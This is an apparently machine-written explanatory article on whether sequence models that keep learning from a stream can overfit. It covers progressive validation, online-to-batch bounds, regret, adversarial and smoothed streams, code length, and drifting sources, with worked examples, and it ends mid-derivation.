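# Overfitting in Sequence Models That Keep Learning from a Stream

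## What overfitting means for a model that never stops learning

Overfitting is a common failure in statistics and machine learning in which a model fits the data it learned from more closely than it predicts new data of the same kind. The idea developed around fixed training sets, where a researcher trains a model, stops, and then tests it on data held back for the purpose. A sequence model predicts the next item of a sequence, such as a word, price, click or video frame, from the items before it. Some sequence models keep changing their weights, the adjustable numbers that determine their predictions, for as long as new items arrive. These items form a stream, arriving in order, one at a time or in small batches. The model has to predict each item before it can learn from it, so every item serves first as a test. Whether such a model can still overfit depends on the stream, the learner,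 and which of several faults "overfitting" refers to.

### The predict-then-update loop

An online learner is a model that predicts each item in a stream and then updates on that item. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) contrasts this with batch learning, in which a model trains on an entire data set at once and rarely or never updates afterwards.

At step t the learner starts with the weights from step t − 1. It takes in the input, which for a language model is the text so far, and predicts the next item, usually by assigning a probability to each possibility. Then the true item arrives and the program records the loss, which for a language model is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The program updates the weights only after recording the loss, typically by taking a small step in the direction that would have reduced that loss. The size of the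 step is the learning rate. The learner then moves to the next item and, in the strict version of the setting, never sees the old one again.

The average of the recorded losses is the next-step loss, which other literatures call prequential loss or progressive validation. According to the survey *When Meta-Learning Meets Online and Continual Learning* (2023), the most popular way to evaluate online learners is to score each example before the model learns from it, though a researcher can also test the final model on a separate set. Halford writes in *The online machine learning predict/fit switcheroo* that the model sees every observation twice, once to predict and once to update, so the stream acts as both training set and test set.

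Progressive validation gives a fair estimate of error, whereas error on data that a model has already learned from can be far too low. Blum, Kalai and Langford proved in *Beating the Hold-Out* that when items come independently from one fixed source, progressive validation estimates error as well as a held-out set of the same size, while leaving more examples for training. Under that condition, item t is independent of the model at step t, however that model depends on the earlier items. The estimate averages over all the successive models, including the poor early ones, so it can lag behind the quality of the latest one.

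### Weights and context

A language model can use recent text without changing its weights. The text sits in the context window, the stretch of input that the model reads each time it predicts a word, and shapes the prediction from there. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares storing information in the window with storing it in the weights. Text is easy to add to the window, but the window has a length limit, and models use the contents of a long window unevenly. Weights are the hardest to change but give the most stable recall once changed. Much of what looks like learning on the job happens in context. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes AI systems that, without changing their weights, write short notes for later use and keep them in the window, with fuller documentation on disk. A bad note can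 still do harm, but the claim examined here concerns updates to the weights.

Dynamic evaluation is an old way of making such updates in a language model. Gwern's *Dynamic Evaluation* describes it as extra training at runtime. The model predicts the next piece of text, then takes a gradient step on the text it just observed, whereas an ordinary model's weights stay frozen. Test-time training is the wider family of methods that change some weights during use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) prepares the starting weights in advance so that later updates help, and *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) writes information from the prompt into "fast weights" that affect how the model processes later tokens (words or pieces of words).

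A model can use the same information quite differently depending on whether it is in the weights or the context window. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities, with the name always first. They then tested whether the model could pick the right name when given the description. Accuracy was near zero when the facts were in the weights and nearly perfect when the whole data set was in the context window. The gap shrank when the facts belonged to a larger coherent body of knowledge, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers added the model's own in-context inferences to the training data. These were ordinary training runs on a fixed data set, so they provide little evidence about learning from a stream, but they show that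 success with text in the context window is poor evidence of what updating the weights on that text would have achieved.

### The claim that there is nothing to overfit

A model can overfit a fixed training set by going over the same text repeatedly. Suppose a phrase occurs once in the text and the next word happens to be "Tuesday", though the source could have continued in many ways. With repeated passes, the model can keep lowering its training loss by pushing the probability of "Tuesday" towards one. Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, shows that the weights with the lowest loss on a finite set leave no uncertainty at any training input. The model's overconfidence then raises its loss on new text where the phrase continues differently.

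Repetition produces this pattern in real language models. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), models that made more passes over fewer distinct tokens had lower training loss and higher held-out loss, although the differences were insignificant after only a few repeats. Some repetition helps, however. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) trained models of seven sizes, from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On a web corpus, four or six passes gave the lowest test loss at every size, but on a corpus of code, twelve passes did worse than one.

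A model that makes a single pass over its data never trains on the same example twice, so it can't fit that example more closely by returning to it. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) tested single-pass training in language models. Komatsuzaki trained a model of 45 million parameters for 65,000 steps in two ways, either once through 450 million tokens or ten times through 45 million. The single-pass run matched the best loss of the ten-pass run after about 20,000 steps. He reported that under one-pass training "no overfitting occurs", that regularisation (any technique that restrains a model from fitting its data too closely) only slowed learning, and that the average training loss over the last few batches roughly equalled test loss. The slides of UBC's *Online Learning* (2020) likewise describe one-pass learning as something that "can't overfit", though it can underfit.

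Aitchison states the argument behind these statements most precisely. If each new item comes from the source independently of the model's current weights, the gradient on that item is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the loss on new data. On average, each update therefore moves the weights in a direction that improves prediction of data the model has never seen. This no longer holds when a model revisits its data, because its weights already depend on those items.

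In its strongest form, the claim is that the model has nothing to overfit, because there is no training set on which its performance could look better than it is. Every item is new to the model when the model is scored on it, so memorising an old item improves the score only if it also helps with new ones.

Aitchison's version has conditions that the slogan leaves out. The items must be fresh and independent, the learning rate must be small enough, and a model that starts out overfitted may remain so after a little training. Independence is hard to meet in a live stream, because consecutive words come from the same document and sources change. A small learning rate matters even when the data are ideal, because an unbiased update can still be very noisy.

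### Three meanings of the word

Overfitting has no single agreed definition, even for fixed data. Slides from HLRS, the high-performance computing centre in Stuttgart, list several: a model that does not generalise, one that is too complex and does not generalise, or one whose training error is lower than it should be. The slides also warn that some researchers now use "benign overfitting" for models that fit their training data perfectly and do no harm, which contradicts the older, purely negative usage. For an online learner, it helps to distinguish three quantities.

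The **generalisation gap** is next-step loss minus loss on seen data (the current model's error on items it has already learned from). It measures how much better the model performs on old items than on new ones.

**Excess loss** is how much worse the model predicts new data than the best available predictor would. Its causes include too little data and a model too simple for the task. Overfitting is another cause, in which the model follows noise, treating chance patterns in recent items as regularities.

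**Loss on later or different data** is the model's loss after the stream has moved on, or on data from another source. A model may fit last week's data very well and perform badly on next week's or last year's. This is usually what practitioners mean by overfitting. *Predictive Repair Management Using a Multi-Head Attention Transformer and Online Learning* (2026) describes a model that forecasts four months of repair data, trains on the outcomes, and then forecasts the next four. It warns against forgetting past patterns and "overfitting recent data", and recommends a lower learning rate and few passes over each new batch. Because the model sees each batch more than once, the method falls outside the setting of the claim.

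### A learner that repeats the last label

A small example shows how these quantities differ. Inputs come in ten types. Each type has a usual label, A or B, but each item has a 20% chance of getting the other label. The items arrive independently and the source never changes. Nobody can predict which labels will be flipped, so the best possible error rate is 20%.

One learner stores the last label it saw for each type and repeats it. It makes no errors on the ten items it has just stored, one per type. On a new item, it errs when either the stored label or the new one was flipped, but not both, so its error rate is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. Lecture notes from Ohio State give the general result, which Cover and Hart proved in 1967: a rule that copies the label of the nearest stored example has a long-run error of at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the best achievable error. Here R is 20%, so the learner's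 error rate equals that limit.

A more patient learner predicts the majority of all past labels for the type. If p is the probability that the majority is wrong, its error rate is 0.2 + 0.6p. With three past labels that comes to 26.2%, with five to 23.5%, and with eleven to 20.7%, so it closes in on 20%. The long-run figures are these:

| Learner | Error on the latest item of each type | Error on all past items | Next-step error | Excess over the best possible |
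|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the last label | 0% | 32% | 32% | 12 points |
| Takes the majority | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

Both learners make one pass over fresh, independent data and predict every item before learning from it, yet one of them overfits, and more data will not fix this. Scoring each item before updating makes the error visible in the next-step loss, which is 32% from the second item of each type onwards, but does not lower it. The cause cannot be identified from this loss alone, because the majority learner would get the same score on a stream whose labels flipped 32% of the time. An observer needs a second learner, or some other estimate of the best possible loss, to know that 12 of those 32 percentage points were avoidable.

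Both learners can be described by the same update rule. For every type, each keeps a number q that estimates how often the label is B, and updates it by q ← q + η(y − q), where y is 1 for label B and 0 for label A, and η is the learning rate. This is gradient descent on squared error, and with this data the gradient is unbiased whatever the value of η. The first learner sets η to 1, so q becomes the last label, while the majority rule comes from shrinking η as one over the number of labels seen, which makes q their running average. The argument from unbiased gradients therefore applies equally to both learners, and only the condition that the learning rate is small separates them. Large steps are also used in practice by passive-aggressive classifiers, a well-known family of online methods. In their basic form, these change the weights just enough to get the latest item right. Gentler variants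 cap the step because mislabelled items would otherwise cause large changes to the weights.

The size of the gap depends on which past items it is measured against. The repeating learner has a gap of 32 points on its ten latest items but none on its whole history, because it has forgotten the older labels and gets 32% of them wrong, as it does with new items. Checking only the whole history would therefore miss the overfitting, even though the learner follows noise all the time.

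A model can also fit noisy training data almost perfectly and still predict new inputs well. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, studies learners that do this kind of fitting on a fixed set of 4,096 examples, in a task where the best possible error is 15%. Copying the nearest stored example gives 27% error on new inputs. A learner that keeps every training label in a look-up table, but answers unfamiliar inputs by majority vote, comes within about 0.1 points of the best possible. Nikolaou separates what a learner stores from what it expresses in its predictions on new inputs, and finds that excess loss follows expression, so storing noise is harmless if the model does not use it. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) calls overfitting "tempered" when error settles above the best possible level however much data arrives. In its experiment on images of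 handwritten digits with some training labels flipped, the error from copying the nearest example levelled off in this way, while the error from averaging over many neighbours approached zero on clean test labels.

If the source changes, the ranking of the two learners can reverse. Suppose that after 1,000 labels of each type, every usual label switches. The majority learner then errs 80% of the time, and it needs roughly another 1,000 labels of each type before the new majority outweighs the old. The repeating learner is back at 32% after one item of each type. The majority learner adapts slowly because it counts all its past labels, which is also what protected it from noise.

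Real online learners fall somewhere between these two extremes, and several kinds of evidence help show where. Learning theory gives guarantees, under exact assumptions, for one pass over independent data and for streams whose source drifts. Controlled experiments vary one factor at a time, such as how often data repeat or how similar neighbouring items are. Similarity between neighbours matters because it can inflate next-step scores. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (2023), a classifier that did not use the images at all scored remarkably well by predicting from recent labels. Language models that update while they read can be compared directly with a frozen model on real text. Tests of facts learned in sequence measure more than loss. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that a model recites a newly stored fact easily but uses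 it less easily. Systems in live use face real drift and have real consequences, but so much changes at once that overfitting is hard to isolate.

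## What theory guarantees for one pass over fresh data

When items come independently from one unchanging source (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., data), next-step loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data, and over a long stream it is also accurate. This holds for any learner, from a table of counts to a neural network. The claim that a single-pass learner has nothing to overfit starts from this result, but the result doesn't guarantee that the loss is low, which depends on the learner and its learning rate.

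### Why next-step loss is unbiased

Let zₜ be the item at step t, and wₜ₋₁ the learner's weights just before that item arrives. The true loss F(w) is the average loss of weights w on new items from the source. Computing F exactly requires knowing the whole source, but the program records the loss of wₜ₋₁ on zₜ.

Once the first t − 1 items have arrived, the weights wₜ₋₁ are fixed, because they depend only on those items and on any random numbers the program has drawn. The next item zₜ is still random and is independent of the earlier ones, so averaging the recorded loss over the possible values of zₜ gives F(wₜ₋₁), by the definition of true loss. This holds for every possible history, so averaging over histories shows that the expected next-step loss at step t equals the expected true loss of wₜ₋₁. Summing over the steps gives the same equality for the whole stream.

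This proof does not depend on the number of weights or the form of the update. The equality holds even if the learner memorises every item or changes its own learning rate in response to its errors. It fails if the program scores an item after learning from it, because the weights then depend on that item.

### From an average to a confidence bound

An unbiased estimate can still be far off on any one stream. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2004), in *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms*, showed how far off it is likely to be. Their method, called online-to-batch conversion, turns an online learner's record into a statement about its performance on new data.

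At each step, take the true loss of the current model minus the loss that the program recorded. Given the past, this difference averages zero, and if losses lie between 0 and 1, it lies between −1 and 1. The differences are not independent of one another, because an early item affects every later model, so the usual formulas for averages of independent numbers do not apply. But their running total is a martingale. It behaves like the winnings of a gambler in a fair game, who may set each stake in the light of earlier rounds but has to set it before the coin lands. The Hoeffding–Azuma inequality covers this case: the chance that the total after T steps reaches ε is at most exp(−ε²/2T). Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives √(2T ln(1/δ)). Dividing by T gives the result, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

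average true loss of the successive models ≤ average next-step loss + √(2 ln(1/δ)/T)

With T = 10,000 items and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.024, so a learner with a next-step error of 10% has, with 95% confidence, an average true error below 12.5%. With a million items, the term falls to 0.0024. The same argument works in the opposite direction (*Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning*, 2019), so next-step loss is also unlikely to be far above the average true loss.

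The guarantee requires independent items and a loss that stays within a known range. Consecutive words are not independent, so the plausible unit is a whole document, and T counts documents. A language model's loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, which has no upper limit. One remedy is to mix a little uniform guessing into the predictions. If a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 1% of its probability to a uniform guess, its loss per token cannot exceed ln(5,000,000), or about 15.4. The margin grows by a factor of about 15.4, to about 0.38 for 10,000 documents and 0.04 for a million.

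### Regret, and where the number of parameters comes in

The bound so far shows that the learner's record is reliable. To show that the learner is good, a theorem has to compare it with something, and the usual comparison is regret: the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. The textbook *Online Learning* adds this to the previous result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average true loss of the successive models is at most

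F(u) + R/T + 2√(2 ln(2/δ)/T)

where u is the best fixed model in the class, after allowing for the regret bound, and R is the bound on the learner's regret against u. The last term is larger than before because it covers chance twice, once for the learner and once for the comparison model. For T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 it is about 0.054.

The number of parameters is absent from this formula unless it enters through R. For gradient descent on a convex loss (a bowl-shaped one, where blending two settings of the weights never gives a worse loss than blending their losses), it need not enter at all. If D is the distance from the starting weights to the comparison model, L the largest possible gradient and η a constant learning rate, the regret is at most

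D²/(2η) + ηL²T/2

The D² term is the regret from steps too small to reach good weights in time, and the other term is the regret from steps so large that the weights shift too much in response to individual items. Choosing η = D/(L√T) balances them and bounds the regret by DL√T, or DL/√T per item. The number of weights does not appear in this bound.

The two learners with flipped labels show how the bound depends on the learning rate. They see a single input type with 10,000 labels, and the loss is half the squared error, so D and L are at most 1. With η = 0.01, the bound on regret per item is 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01. With η = 1, the learner repeats the last label, and the bound is just over 0.5. This learner's actual regret is 0.08 per item, and neither figure shrinks as the stream grows. So regret stays low in Aitchison's version of the claim because the learning rate is small.

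Other regret bounds do depend on the parameter count. A learner that weights N fixed models by their past performance can keep its regret over T items below √((T ln N)/2). Treating every setting of p 32-bit weights as a separate model makes ln N about 22p, so the bound on regret per item is about √(11p/T). This is below 1, the worst possible loss, only once the stream has more than 11 items per weight. No general regret bound covers gradient descent on neural networks, whose loss is not convex in the weights. One pass over fresh data still gives a valid estimate of a network's loss, but theory does not guarantee that this loss is near the best possible.

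### What the bound leaves open

The bound applies to the average true loss of all the models the learner passed through. Suppose the first 9,999 models each have a true loss of 0.1, and then one bad update produces a model with a loss of 1. The average rises to 0.10009, a change well within the margin of 0.024. The average is the right measure for a service whose users met each model in turn, but anyone who stops the learner and keeps its final weights needs a guarantee about the final model.

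Theorists have several ways of extracting one good model from the sequence that a single pass produces. *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization* (Mahdavi, 2014) describes the simplest, picking one of the models at random, which gives an expected loss exactly equal to the average over the sequence. If the loss is convex, averaging the weights is at least as good. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues score each saved model on the part of the stream that came after it, with a penalty where that part is short, and keep the best. *Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for choosing by recorded loss that never does worse than a random pick when the recorded losses are independent. It also proves that no rule beats a random pick in every case in the sequential setting, where each model depends on earlier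 results.

Some guarantees cover the latest model. *Anytime Online-to-Batch Conversions, Optimism, and Acceleration* (2019) changes the learner to compute gradients at the running average of its weights, so the guarantee applies to the model in use. For linear regression, *Last Iterate Risk Bounds of SGD with Decaying Stepsize* (2021) shows that with a suitably decaying learning rate, the final weights are worse than the averaged weights by at most logarithmic factors. Both results depend on a particular learning procedure, so neither covers a live system that trains a neural network with a constant learning rate.

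The bound can also be valid when the loss is high. After 10,000 items, the learner that repeats the last label would have a 95% bound of about 34.5% on its true error, and that bound would be correct even though the learner overfits throughout.

The guarantee ends once the learner reuses old items. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) studies stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates on one item or small batch at a time, on convex losses. With n items and a learning rate of about 1/√n, one pass achieves the best possible rate, an excess loss of about 1/√n. The paper constructs problems in which a second pass at the same learning rate raises the excess loss to a constant that does not shrink as n grows. The weights can come to encode the items during the first pass, and because of this,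 gradients in the second pass can move the weights towards values that fit the old items but fail on new ones.

These are worst cases, and their severity depends on the learning rate η. From the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess loss after T total steps is of order 1/(ηT) + η√T. With 10,000 items and η = 0.01, the η√T term is about 1.4 after two passes. With 10,000 passes and η = 0.000001, both terms are about 0.01, the same order as for a single pass. This agrees with *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (2020), which proves near-optimal loss after n passes over n items. Reusing data is therefore compatible with good prediction, as the language models that gained from four or six passes suggest, but online-to-batch conversion cannot prove it. The Deep Bootstrap experiments test the effect of reuse in real networks by comparing image classifiers trained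 on fresh and on reused data.

### One pass with more parameters than items

A model with more weights than items can fit every item exactly, including the noise. Large networks are normally in this position early in their stream, and older statistical theory predicts that they will generalize poorly. Results for one-pass SGD show that this can happen but is far from inevitable.

The clearest evidence comes from linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. In *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021) simulated a model with 2,000 weights, trained in one pass over i.i.d. data (fresh samples from an unchanging source) with a constant learning rate and averaged weights. Because of noise, the best possible loss on new data was 1. They ran three versions of the problem, which differed only in how the variation of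 the inputs was spread over directions. In one version, the model overfit in the ordinary sense, with a loss below 1 on seen data and a poor loss on new data. In another, the loss on seen data also fell below 1, but the model predicted new data well. In the third, the model predicted new data well and tended to forget the items it had learned from.

Their theorem explains the difference. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions, largest first, and let N be the number of items. Directions with a variance of at least 1/(ηN) count in full, and the number of them is the effective dimension k*. Weaker directions count only through the sum of their squared variances. The share of the excess loss that comes from noise in the labels is proportional to

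k*/N + Nη² × (sum of λᵢ² over the weaker directions)

For example, the data might have 100 strong directions with variance 0.005 each and a million weak ones with variance 0.0000005 each. With a learning rate of 1/6 and 10,000 items, the cut-off is 0.0006, so k* is 100 and the k*/N term is 0.01. The weak directions add about 0.00007. A model with 1,000,100 weights is therefore about as sensitive to noise as one with 100.

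This protection also keeps the learner from learning most of the true signal in the weak directions, which adds a separate term to the excess loss. The theorem assumes i.i.d. data, squared error, inputs without very heavy tails, a learning rate below a limit set by the total variance, and averaged weights. Zou and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, up to constant factors, for Gaussian inputs with a correctly specified model. The same effective dimension appears in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026). *Accelerating Single-Pass SGD for Generalized Linear Prediction* (2026) extends single-pass theory beyond squared error, with a statistical error term that no method can improve in the worst case.

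Even in convex problems, the generalisation gap (loss on new items minus loss on old ones) is a poor guide to excess loss. In *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022) built a problem in which one pass of SGD predicts new items about as well as any method can, but has a far higher loss on the items it has already seen. Each item is a long string of 0s and 1s in which 1s are rare, and the loss penalises weight on positions where the item has a 1. The rest of the loss steers each update to a position where every earlier item happened to have a 1. Weight there adds a lot of loss on the old items and almost none on new ones, which nearly always have a 0 in that position. The gap is therefore large and negative, whereas overfitting usually makes it positive. The number of weights in this construction grows exponentially with the number of items, but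 Vansover-Hager and colleagues later reduced this to roughly linear growth.

For neural networks, the available proofs mostly concern the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is so wide, and each weight moves so little during training, that it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Zhu and Xu (2021), in *One-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in overparametrized two-layer neural networks*, proved that the prediction error of a two-layer network in this regime converges in one pass over streaming data. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026), earlier work had shown that the error of deep networks goes to zero after one pass but gave no rate, while the best possible rates for one-pass SGD had been proved only for shallow networks with smooth activation functions. Large language models are deep and learn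 features that change during training, so these theorems support conclusions about them only by analogy.

### A stream that forces an error at every step

Everything so far assumes i.i.d. data. Without it, even a very simple set of rules can become impossible to learn. A threshold rule labels a number 1 if it is at or above some cut-off, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that some cut-off between 0 and 1 labels every item correctly, and that the learner always uses the midpoint of the cut-offs that agree with everything it has seen.

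This learner makes few errors on i.i.d. data. It can err on a new item only if the item falls between the largest number so far labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. Such an item becomes one of the two closest to the true cut-off, one on either side. The latest of t i.i.d. items is equally likely to take any place in the order, so the chance of this is at most 2/t. Over 10,000 items, the learner therefore makes fewer than 19 errors on average.

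Learning theory measures the simplicity of a set of rules by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of items that the rules can label in every possible way. Threshold rules have VC dimension 1 because they can label a single item either 0 or 1 but cannot label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. *Low-Cost Learning via Active Data Procurement* (Abernethy, Chen and colleagues, 2015) restates the classic result that a learner given n i.i.d. items can come within about √(v log n/n) of the best rule in a set with VC dimension v.

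Now suppose an opponent chooses each item after studying the learner. The opponent first presents 0.5. If the learner predicts 1, the opponent declares the label to be 0, which puts the cut-off above 0.5, and presents 0.75 next. If the learner predicts 0, the opponent declares 1 and presents 0.25. The opponent keeps presenting the midpoint of the remaining interval and contradicting the learner. The interval halves each time but never becomes empty, so a cut-off that fits the whole stream always exists, yet the learner errs at every step. A learner that randomises its predictions would still be wrong half the time against an opponent who picks each label by tossing a coin.

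After a single pass in which it predicted each item before learning from it, the learner's current rule fits every past item and fails on every new one, a generalisation gap of 100 points. The recorded loss still accurately measures the predictions made during the pass, but it doesn't guarantee that later predictions will be correct.

The Littlestone dimension measures how vulnerable a set of rules is to such an opponent. It is defined using a tree with an item at each branching point, where the opponent goes left after declaring the label 0 and right after declaring 1. The dimension is the greatest depth such a tree can have if every path from top to bottom agrees with some rule in the set. For threshold rules, repeatedly halving the interval builds a tree of any depth, so their Littlestone dimension is infinite. Littlestone proved in 1988 that when some rule in the set is always right,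 the dimension is exactly the number of errors an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz extended the result in 2009 to streams with noise, where regret per item can shrink towards zero on every stream only if the Littlestone dimension is finite.

The opponent can force errors forever only if the inputs are infinitely precise. If they can take only a million values, it can force only about 20 errors. Few real streams have a deliberate opponent, though a spam filter comes close, since senders can see what gets through and adjust. Milder departures from i.i.d. data also break the proof, because the next item, given the past, is no longer a fresh draw from the source. *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi, 2024) recovers the bounds for correlated data whose dependence fades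 with time, with an extra term for how fast it fades. Drifting sources need a different treatment.

### Sources that cannot aim precisely

The halving strategy works only if the opponent can place items in an ever smaller interval. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty studied opponents that can't do this in their 2020 and 2021 work on smoothed online learning. In their model, the opponent still reacts to everything the learner has done, but at each step it chooses a distribution for the next item instead of the item itself. That distribution may not give any region more than 1/σ times its probability under a fixed reference distribution. With σ = 1, the data are i.i.d. draws from the reference distribution. As σ approaches 0, the restriction on the opponent disappears.

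Threshold rules again show why this helps. Suppose the reference distribution is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and we use the same midpoint learner. Each error at least halves the interval of cut-offs that fit the data so far, so after k errors its length is at most 2⁻ᵏ. The learner can err again only if an item lands inside that interval, and the probability of this at each step is at most 2⁻ᵏ/σ. If σ is 0.001, the opponent can make items up to 1,000 times as likely to land in a given region as they would be under the uniform distribution. Even then, after 24 errors, the expected number of further errors in 10,000 steps is at most about 0.6.

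| How the stream arises | Errors of the midpoint learner in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| i.i.d. items | fewer than 19 on average |
| Opponent with σ = 0.001 | fewer than 25 on average |
| Opponent with full control | 10,000 |

Haghtalab and colleagues proved a general version. For a set of rules with VC dimension v, the regret is at most √(Tv ln(1/σ)), up to logarithmic factors, even against an opponent that adapts. Their proof embeds the opponent's stream in a larger i.i.d. sample. If one draws roughly 1/σ times a logarithmic factor items from the reference distribution at each step, then with high probability one of them can serve as the opponent's item. VC theory applies to the larger sample, whose size affects the regret only through its logarithm.

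Smoothness is plausible for sensor readings or prices, where measurement noise blurs each value. It is harder to judge for text, because documents have no natural reference distribution and a source can repeat a document word for word. The result also compares the learner with the best fixed rule, which may do badly if the right answer changes during the stream.

### Next-step loss as compressed length

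If next-step loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual item, the total loss over any stream is the length in bits to which the learner can compress it. This requires no assumption about where the data came from. The probabilities of successive items multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so their logarithms add. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, turns a sequence with probability P into a message at most about two bits longer than −log₂ P. The receiver starts with the same weights, decodes the first item, makes the same update as the sender, decodes the second, and so on, so the sender never has to transmit the updated weights.

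Scoring each item before learning from it penalises memorisation, because an item can shorten the code only for items that come after it. In an ordinary compression scheme, the sender trains a model, then sends the weights and whatever the model fails to predict, so storing the data in the weights saves nothing because the weights must be sent too. Rissanen's minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, can therefore use the cumulative next-step loss directly. Dawid, who coined "prequential" in 1984 from "predictive" and "sequential", argued for judging a forecaster only on the forecasts it actually made and what then happened.

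Code length in bits measures how much a learner loses by following noise. Suppose 10,000 labels from the example with 20% flips are sent to a receiver that already has the inputs. Uncompressed, the labels take 10,000 bits. Encoding them with the true rates takes about 7,219. A learner that keeps smoothed running counts for each of the ten types needs at most about 60 bits more than the best fixed rates would, and this excess is its regret. A learner that repeats the last label needs about 9,044 bits if it gives that label a probability of 68%, which is how often the label is right. If it gives that label 99% instead, as an overconfident memoriser would, it needs about 21,400 bits, more than twice the uncompressed length.

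So even a learner that overfits throughout can compress its stream. A shorter code is better only in comparison with another learner's code for the same data. The receiver must also already have the starting weights. If those weights come from earlier training on the same text, the receiver already has some of the information in the message, and the short code does not show that the model predicts unseen text well. A code length also describes only the data already seen, so it predicts future loss only if future data resemble past data.

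## What theory says about learning from recent data when the source changes

Guarantees for learning from one pass over fresh data assume that the source stays the same. When the source changes, old items become misleading, so a learner has to give them less weight than new ones to stay current. In *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) give finance, consumer preferences and weather as examples of changing sources. They also mention language models, which train on snapshots of websites and then have to deal with later news and altered programming interfaces. Because the learner discounts old data, only a limited number of items count at any time, and chance patterns in those items affect its predictions. A longer stream does not remove this effect, because the extra items grow old too.

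### Tracking a mean that moves

The simplest case is a learner that predicts one number whose underlying level wanders, such as the daily sales of a product. At each step the level θ moves by a random amount with mean zero and variance q. The source then produces an item x, which is θ plus random noise with variance r. The learner holds an estimate m, predicts that the next item will equal m, and after seeing x moves m a fraction h of the way towards it:

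m ← m + h(x − m)

The two label learners described earlier use the same rule, with h as the learning rate, but here the target moves.

Let e = m − θ be the error of the estimate at the moment of prediction, and let P be its variance. The update shrinks the error to (1 − h)e and adds h times the noise in x. The level then moves, which adds a change with variance q. These three contributions are independent and average zero, so their variances add, and one step turns P into

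(1 − h)²P + h²r + q

The error settles at the value of P that a step leaves unchanged:

P = (h²r + q)/(h(2 − h))

In squared error, the learner's next-step loss is r + P. Nobody can avoid r, and P is the excess over a predictor that knew the current level. With r = 1 and q = 0.01, the formula gives these values:

| Learning rate h | Excess from noise, hr/(2 − h) | Excess from drift, q/(h(2 − h)) | Total excess P |
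|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 1.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.503 | 0.508 |

With h = 1 the learner repeats the last item, including its noise, while with h = 0.01 it averages out the noise but lags far behind the level. The best h solves h²r + hq − q = 0, which gives about 0.095 here, with P = q/h, or about 0.105. Engineers have known this trade-off for decades from adaptive filters, which adjust their weights by a small gradient step on each sample of a signal. According to *Stationary and Nonstationary Learning Characteristics of the LMS Adaptive Filter*, faster adaptation increases the error from gradient noise and reduces the error from lag, and their sum is smallest when the two are equal.

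If the noise and the moves are Gaussian, no method can beat 0.105 in the long run, even one that stores the whole stream. This is because the rule, at the best h, matches the steady state of the Kalman filter, the optimal estimator for this problem. About half of the remaining error comes from noise in recent items, and suppressing more of that noise would add more error from lag than it removed. So when the source drifts, even the best learner is somewhat sensitive to noise, and only error above this minimum is avoidable.

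The cost also depends on how the level moves. Random moves partly cancel. If the level instead rose by 0.1 at every step, which is the typical size of a move in the example, the estimate would trail it by 0.1/h and the excess would be hr/(2 − h) + (0.1/h)². The best h is then about 0.31 and the excess about 0.29, nearly three times as high, unless the learner also models the trend. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) gives a bound of this form for stochastic gradient descent. Let η be the learning rate, σ² the variance of the gradient noise, μ the curvature of the loss (how steeply it rises away from the best weights) and Δ the distance that the best weights move per step. With a constant η, the squared distance from the best weights falls until it reaches a level of order

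ησ²/μ + (Δ/(μη))²

and no choice of η removes both terms. The paper also shows that a learning rate that starts high and decays geometrically may reach the best achievable level sooner than a constant one.

### How few items the learner uses

The learner follows noise even if the drift never comes. Set q to 0, so that the source is i.i.d., but keep h fixed, as a learner must if it cannot rule out a change. Before the update, its squared error on an item averages r + hr/(2 − h), which equals 2r/(2 − h). The update multiplies the distance between the estimate and the item by 1 − h, so the squared error on the same item falls to (1 − h)² times what it was. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap on the latest item:

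2r/(2 − h) × (1 − (1 − h)²) = 2hr

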